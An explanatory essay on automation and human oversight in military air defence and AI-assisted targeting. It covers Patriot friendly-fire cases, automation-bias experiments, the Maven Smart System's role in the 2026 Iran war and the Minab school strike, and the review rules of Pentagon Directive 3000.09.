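The argument for letting the software fire is that people are too slow for a mass missile attack. If ten missiles arrive together and an operator needs eight seconds to check each one, the last check ends after 80 seconds. The missile in the earlier example would have landed after 67. Hawley accepts this himself, and warns that operators who distrust the software and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed. (US weapons policy makes an exception for some supervised defences of this kind.)

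Strict human control can make an air defence system too slow to stop a missile. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask, so Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended.

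Letting the software fire at ballistic missiles but requiring approval for everything else might have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, because the software had classified the false track as a ballistic missile. It might be safer to have a second radar confirm a track before the system fires. Interference at one radar would probably not create the same false missile on another, and computers could compare the tracks quickly enough. But this needs the data links between systems that the Defense Science Board found missing.

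### What the armed forces changed

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot is not always right. The Army increased oversight of firing decisions and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Trainees now learn to question the system's labels and to confirm or disprove them. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot.

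The British inquiry led to changes on the aircraft's side. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. Both measures give the aircrew a chance to correct a fault that the Patriot crew cannot see.

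The Army did less to improve operators' expertise. By 2017 it had not substantially lengthened training and was still moving soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that operators kept making similar mistakes in tests of software upgrades, especially when events didn't follow the script. In 2005 DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, had pointed out that evaluating a Patriot battalion properly requires simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

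Hawley attributes part of the difficulty to the Pentagon's acquisition process, which fixes requirements first and leaves most evaluation until development is almost complete. If testers then find that operators cannot supervise the system, there is rarely time or money to redesign it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) similarly uses the Patriot shootdowns and the *McCain* collision to argue that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

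### An experiment on identifying aircraft

Accidents cannot show how often people follow wrong advice from a computer, because nobody counts the times they reject it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as wing and tail shape.

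The participants practised on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit. Then they had ten test rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, most received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their minds, though some rounds included no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing.

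Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they switched depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that people with the least background switched 20 percent of the time, those with a little more 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. The researchers interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. People who had done well in practice also switched less often.

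Some of the switching may have been sensible, however, rather than automation bias, because the advice was often correct and participants were poor at the task on their own. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The share of switches that led to the right answer is more revealing. Among people who had done poorly during practice, it rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

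A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that a public sample was suitable because fairly junior personnel would do such a task and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, against 52 percent for the public. They switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, against 9.0 percent for the public. When the researchers considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

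The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds counted roughly equals all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, so the figure seems to include rounds in which people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

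Cadets are closer to Patriot operators than the general public is, but they were volunteers taking a short survey and were not under fire. The researchers could not establish whether training caused the difference. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas the Patriot crew saw the software's answer from the start, in the Tornado's symbol. People who never form an independent judgement may be more likely to accept the computer's, so the experiment could underestimate the problem.

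### USS Gettysburg and the Iran war

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18F from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea, just after Houthi drones and cruise missiles had attacked the carrier group. Both aviators survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser also fired at another F/A-18, whose crew felt the turbulence as the missile passed and saw it fall into the water.

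U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough. The summary does not list a software upgrade or a faulty data link as a contributing factor.

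The full investigation found serious problems with the links. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network ships and fighters use to share their positions, regularly went down. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had also been failing for weeks, and the group had done essentially nothing about it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists out-of-date IFF displays and a failure to match IFF replies with the network that combines radar data from different ships and aircraft.

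The Navy had Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, but its operators also could not always see the signal on their screens. This was two decades after the Defense Science Board heard a briefing on Mode 5's development in February 2004. As with the Tornado, a crew under attack had to identify an aircraft without the information that would have shown it was friendly.

The 2026 war with Iran has brought more cases, but much less is known about them. On 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew ejected safely. But Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) says a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot them down. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.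 Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the losses to friendly fire, citing CENTCOM. Until investigators establish which weapon shot down the jets, the incident cannot count as evidence about ground-based air defence or its software.

CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft mistakenly targeted an American F-16 lost near the strait on 4 December. This was not a case of ground-based air defence. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) notes that the military has not yet released its full findings. No official finding so far appears to link either incident to an upgrade or to a failed connection between systems.

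## AI-assisted targeting with the Maven Smart System

Staff who plan strikes on bases and buildings can have years to identify their targets, which don't move, while a Patriot crew may have a minute to identify what is flying towards it. The staff's work, called targeting, is also a legacy system, but one made up of databases, staff roles and approval steps rather than a vehicle. The US military has retrofitted it with the Maven Smart System, a software platform that uses machine learning to find possible targets and puts most of the staff's work on one screen. Maven does not fire weapons itself, and whether such software counts as a weapon depends on the rules on approval and testing.

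### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, lists the steps that Army units practise. With the assessment that follows a strike, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Analysts find a possible target in satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted signals or documents.
2. They identify it and fix its location.
3. Staff remove anything that is not a lawful, valid target.
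4. They rank what is left.
5. They match each target to a unit and a munition, and ask permission to strike.
6. A commander grants or refuses permission, and the unit fires.
7. Analysts study new pictures to see what the strike did.

The commander must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Target vetting, in which analysts confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

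The assessment after a strike has three stages. Cohen explains in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened.

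Before Maven, people carried information from step to step. Many sensors and databases used their own data formats, which made them hard to connect. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had taken eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that analysts sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

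All this handling was slow and created errors, but it also gave several people a reason to open each file. Someone retyping coordinates might notice that the accompanying photograph was nine years old, and someone printing a map might see a playground. If no written procedure counts this handling as a check, a new system can remove that check without anyone deciding to.

Nobody knows how often such accidental checks worked. People can copy a file without paying attention to it, just as Bainbridge found that operators could keep logs without noticing the numbers. The manual procedure also failed in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not have the embassy's correct location, and that no reviewer caught the mistake.

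### What Maven adds and what people still do

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner.

According to CSIS, the platform now uses image-recognition models to search satellite pictures and live drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The platform merges these detections with other data on one map. The version used by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could carry out a strike. Large language models, which interpret and generate text, answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

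| Task | Before Maven | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Analysts search pictures and video. | Software marks possible targets. |
| Identifying it | Analysts compare material from separate systems. | Software proposes a label, and an analyst confirms or rejects it. |
| Choosing a weapon | Staff compare what is available. | Software ranks the options, and a user picks one. |
| Approving the strike | A commander decides. | A commander decides, with the request on the same platform. |
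| Assessing the result | Analysts study new pictures. | Analysts do the same, with the sensor feeds on the same platform. |

A human is in the loop, because no strike goes ahead until a person orders it. Of the stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describe, Maven does most of the information gathering, much of the analysis and part of the decision-making. The person who approves a target therefore relies on the software for much of the information used to judge it. In earlier tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since its early exercises.

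Accounts differ on how large a role Anthropic's Claude, the language model Maven has used, plays in choosing targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

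Analysts may also have to switch to a different model and learn again where it goes wrong, like the safety pilots whose AI agents changed between flights. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would go into Maven.

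### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise between June 2023 and February 2024. She reports that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

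The comparison is about efficiency, and Probasco does not say how the Army measured it. The comparison is not evidence that 20 people would catch as many mistakes as 2,000. An exercise also has no residents to harm, so a missed check may go unnoticed.

One episode is evidence for the value of small, expert teams. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed less well as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. They knew the tool well and could call on engineers. Most users today probably don't have the same knowledge and support, since CSIS estimates that there are now about 80,000 of them.

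Army leaders hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds each if 20 people share the work.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. On the first day, the average interval was

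86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target.

If 20 people, as many as in the Army's cell, had reviewed the targets in parallel without rest, each target would have received

20 × 86.4 seconds ≈ 29 minutes.

The real number of reviewers is not public, so the 29 minutes only illustrates the scale. The true figure could be much higher, because there may have been hundreds of reviewers and because staff had developed many of the targets long before the war. It could also be lower, since the same 20 people working eight-hour shifts would have less than 10 minutes per target, and even less if two of them had to review each one.

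The same calculation for 2,000 people gives 48 hours of labour per target. If only 3 percent of that went on analysis, as Cukor estimated, each target got about 86 minutes of analysis. The fall from 2,000 people to 20 therefore exaggerates the loss of scrutiny, because most of the labour that Maven saves is information gathering. But even if the 20 people spend all of their 29 minutes per target on analysis, that is still only a third of the earlier analysis time.

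The pace of targeting could go higher. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, who said image recognition had raised the rate from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and Claude had raised it to 5,000. At that rate, 20 reviewers would have under six minutes for each target. But according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

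### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one was American. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three Tomahawk cruise missiles, while most witnesses quoted elsewhere describe two missiles. Teachers had just told families that the school was closing because of the war. Many bereaved parents said they had 30 minutes or less to collect their children.

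The most detailed official count comes from Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab County, who in April announced 156 deaths. The dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Seventy-three of the pupils were boys, although many news reports describe the school as a girls' school.

Taheri's figure replaced an earlier total of 168. Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 teachers, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, so some outlets may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian casualties, identifies at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Its record also gives a lower minimum of 152, including 117 children, counting only the people on the prosecutor's list whom it could confirm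 from independent sources. In March, AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) noted that the agency had been unable to reach the site to check the toll.

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* adds that a watchtower disappeared and that someone painted pink and blue murals on the walls, bright enough to see from space. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it.

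### Ignored warnings and the question of AI

CNN's sources said in March that CENTCOM had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA information. Later reports describe two missed chances to correct that information. According to the Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. They said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and two of the sources said it contributed directly to the strike.

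Both accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other. A warning that a record is old gives a commander a reason to check it, and the analyst's note would have shown what the check was likely to find. The commanders seem to have had the warning but not the note.

AI's role is still unclear. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It also quotes officials who told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blame the people who built the target lists.

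The military's investigators examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, according to The New York Times. The public evidence suggests that old information about the site contributed to the strike and that people had opportunities to correct it. It does not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, displayed an existing record of it or had no part in the decision.

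### The inquiry

Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. According to Michigan Public (2026), the military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted a first report in April, which CENTCOM then kept. An official told CNN that the delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

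Analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week of the strike. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. An American official said the investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead together. They added that CENTCOM had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could not learn from the interviews.

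On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump conceded that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

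### How an old record enters a fast system

The official list of potential targets is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The blogger dolos suggests in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* how the school could have stayed on a target list. The naval compound would have received a number in the database while it was still one site, with several aim points, including one on the building that later became the school. Planners would have copied these into a contingency plan for war with Iran, which then went unused between periodic reviews. Dolos presents this as conjecture, but it is consistent with the Los Angeles Times finding that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database.

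Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on The Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. It is not known whether the school was one of them.

A merged display can make old records harder to recognise. When analysts fetched a file from a separate terminal, its source and format gave some clue to its age. On a single map, a symbol based on a 2013 survey may look the same as one based on drone video from the same morning, unless the designers make the age visible. The target-development platform in this case apparently did contain alerts, according to The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, but the commanders could proceed anyway. If a large share of the records carried the same alert, it may have become as easy to ignore as the ground warnings that F-16 pilots learned to disregard.

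DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO, the congressional auditor, criticised long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target list.

Of these problems, the missing connection is most clearly linked to Minab, because the analyst's 2019 note sat in an unconnected tool. The evidence about the delay to MARS is weaker, since nobody appears to have shown that an on-time MARS would have imported the note or prompted someone to act on it. GAO's criticism predated the strike by more than five years and concerned the system as a whole. DIA did not directly address the flaws or the delay when Bloomberg asked about them.

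Outdated records lead to more mistaken strikes when targeting is faster, even if the records are no more common, because the force attacks more targets before anyone can correct the error. Suppose one record in 500 describes a military building that has since become civilian, and analysts need a week to discover why the first mistaken strike happened. At 100 targets a day, the force attacks 700 in that week and makes one or two such mistakes. At 1,000 a day, it attacks 7,000 and makes about 14.

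Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, gave O'Connor a similar warning. He said that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which simply copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thought the greatest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

### The case that software improves review

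Minab can also support an argument for more AI in targeting. The murals, the fence, the website and the map labels were public, and a computer could have compared them with the target list long before the war. Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the people who compile the lists. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing the target list with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

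The comparison would not have to slow a campaign much. If each of 1,000 targets needed an hour of human checking, five people working eight hours a day could finish in 25 working days. Planners had been developing targets in Iran for years and, unlike a Patriot crew, largely decided for themselves how much time they had.

That reasoning does not apply to every target. A mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes, so speed can save lives. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer. A force could reserve the fastest procedure for mobile targets and require a recent picture for fixed ones.

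An automatic comparison would also make errors, because online maps can be wrong and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A match should therefore send the record to a person instead of deleting it. It should also block approval until someone adds new evidence, because another warning that commanders can bypass might have changed nothing at Minab.

Somebody has to ask for such a feature, and Lewis says that armed forces rarely do. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had been moving towards a plan to prevent civilian deaths until Trump administration officials stalled it in 2025. Experts told ProPublica that attack plans now face limited scrutiny before a launch. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

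### The case that approval becomes a formality

Critics of fast targeting doubt that the person who approves a strike is still making a decision. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Its argument is mainly about weapons that act while a person watches, whereas Maven waits for approval, but a person with a queue of proposals can also approve them mechanically. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. He added that a design flaw in the software can easily have outsized effects, because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence into recommendations.

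An analyst who opens a file that is already labeled sees the computer's answer first, as the Patriot crew did. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification experiment, participants sometimes followed a computer's wrong advice, which is some evidence that analysts might accept a wrong label.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before most autonomous attacks. That is enough time to read the label on a building but not to check whether the label is still correct. A longer minimum would help only if reviewers knew what to look for. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for the work as early as 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.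 Analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, as Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan argues in her analysis for The Washington Institute, but that is hard to learn in a shrinking profession.

Neither side has the evidence to settle the matter. The Pentagon does not appear to have published figures that would help, such as how often reviewers reject a target that Maven proposes, how long they spend on each one, and how many approved targets later turn out to be wrong. Even a very high approval rate would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the proposed targets were good or that the reviewers were careless.

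A more direct test would put known errors into the list, such as records that still list a clinic as the barracks it used to be, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. The Army could run this test in Scarlet Dragon with one group of reviewers using Maven and another working from the separate files, giving both groups the same time for each target.

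## Approval and testing when an existing weapon is modified

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers only weapon systems, so it does not require anyone to test Maven's reviewers in this way, but it does apply when engineers add AI to an existing gun or missile launcher. Who must approve such a retrofit depends on what the modified weapon is meant to do by itself, which a single line in a settings menu can determine.

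### Human judgment and the operator's display

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

The standard for human judgment is deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. This is a reasonable defence, since a crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot deliberate like staff who have weeks to plan a strike. But engineers can hardly write a pass-or-fail test for a standard that changes with the situation.

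The directive calls for appropriate judgment but does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it, and it explains how such a weapon can be approved. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

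The rules for displays and controls are more concrete. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive would not have applied to the *McCain*'s console, because a ship's steering is not a weapon, but the console would probably have failed the rule on status, since nobody on the bridge could tell which station had the steering.

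The interface rules set no minimum time for the operator to respond. Another rule partly compensates by requiring the weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

### When a modified weapon needs senior review

If engineers make an existing weapon autonomous, it needs the same senior review as a new autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies.

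Senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

The first review examines the design and the plans for testing, including how the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second requires tests that have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's possible countermeasures, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires a completed legal review.

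The directive requires another review of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment or targets make it substantially different from what officials approved, but it gives no measure of "substantially". If engineers retrain a model every month, it could change a great deal over two years even though each version differs little from the one before. Comparing each version with the approved one would reveal this drift.

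The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 covers notification of these waivers, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

The number of retrofits that have gone through the review is not publicly known. Officials would not say which weapons had been reviewed when a reporter asked repeatedly in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon was still disclosing little about this in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

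### Weapons that need no senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, or a base with people in it, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment as targets, not people.
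- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

Unarmed vehicles and aircraft are outside the directive altogether, however autonomous they are.

Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the second exemption when defending a base against ballistic missiles, so the weapon with perhaps the best-documented fatal mistakes would need no senior review for that use. Limiting the exemption to equipment targets also protects people less than it seems to, because in 2003 Patriot's software classified a Tornado with two people aboard as a missile.

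Armed forces have decades of experience with such defences, which is a better reason for the exemption than the need for speed in a mass attack. Speed is a good reason to let the weapon fire by itself, but not to skip a review that takes place long before any attack. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review.

### A gun and a truck in the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose an army has an old remote-controlled gun on the roof of an armoured vehicle. A gunner inside aims it with a joystick and a camera.

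Engineers give a gun software that searches the camera picture, marks possible targets and ranks them. The gunner chooses one and fires. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The first step in the flow chart is to check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether it is intended only for semi-autonomous use. The gun meets the second condition, so it needs no senior review.

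The engineers then let the same gun fire by itself. This makes it an autonomous weapon, even if the gunner watches and can stop it. No earlier approval covers it, so under the chart, the need for senior review depends on how the gun is used. It is exempt if it shoots down drones that attack the vehicle while the gunner supervises. It needs review if it may also fire at soldiers who approach the vehicle, because it no longer targets only equipment, or if the army sends it forward to hunt tanks, because that is not local defence.

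The army also converts a truck to drive itself. The flow chart does not apply to the truck because it is unarmed, although it could kill someone if it failed to detect the road correctly. The directive also does not cover the converted Black Hawk as long as it is unarmed.

| Retrofit | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun proposes targets and the gunner selects each one | Semi-autonomous | No |
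| Gun fires by itself at drones attacking its crewed vehicle, under supervision | Supervised defence | No |
| Gun fires by itself at soldiers | Autonomous | Yes |
| Gun fires by itself at tanks during an advance | Autonomous | Yes |
| Unarmed truck drives itself | Outside the directive | No |

If soldiers later bolt the gun to the truck, the combination becomes a weapon system. The driving software then helps determine where the gun points and who is nearby, but the engineers who tested the software considered only the truck.

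### How a software setting can decide the category

The gun that proposes targets and the gun that fires by itself could have the same motors, cameras and code, and differ only in a setting that requires the gunner's approval. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the review by delivering the gun with the approval setting switched on.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether any mode is intended to be autonomous, which is harder to inspect than code. A gun that could fire by itself might still pass as semi-autonomous if its manual forbids that use.

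Just Security describes a similar case. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets autonomously, as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must decide whether to attack each target. In practice, the army using the drones therefore reportedly treats a weapon that could be autonomous as semi-autonomous.

This restraint is useful, but a force under pressure could abandon it quickly. The directive requires commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemptions. That rule depends on people knowing which mode the weapon is in. Patriot's commanders also relied on a procedure in 2003, keeping the launchers on standby, and it failed. A physical lock on the firing circuit would be harder to bypass by accident.

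Another setting determines how broadly the operator defines the target. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sees a tank formation and sends a swarm of drones to attack it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear under the directive whether the drones may search for them one by one.

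A rough calculation shows how much the search could widen. At 40 kilometres per hour, a tank can travel about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes. To be sure of including every tank, the drones would have to search

π × 13.3² ≈ 560 square kilometres.

That area might contain tanks that nobody selected, perhaps including friendly ones. If the software cannot tell them apart from the original formation, the operator has in effect selected a type of vehicle, which the directive does not allow for a semi-autonomous weapon. Limiting the search area or the time since the last sighting would make the boundary much clearer.

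### Is targeting software a weapon?

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but it leaves the definition to the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the equipment, people and services it needs to be self-sufficient. Maven has no weapon of its own and serves many units, so a narrow reading leaves it out, but a broad reading could include it as equipment that American forces use to aim their weapons.

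CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting the steps from finding a target to attacking it should itself be treated as a weapon system, and that the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system should change to reflect this. Just Security also warns that definitions centred on individual weapons may become outdated as autonomy moves into networks. It notes that AI agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps don't fit clearly into any of the directive's categories. It recommends more precise definitions rather than a complete overhaul.

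The practical objection to counting a target database as a weapon is that almost any information can contribute to a strike, so a weather forecast might count too. Officials could end up reviewing hundreds of programs and might give less attention to the ones that need it most. It would make more sense to review only software that proposes, labels or ranks targets.

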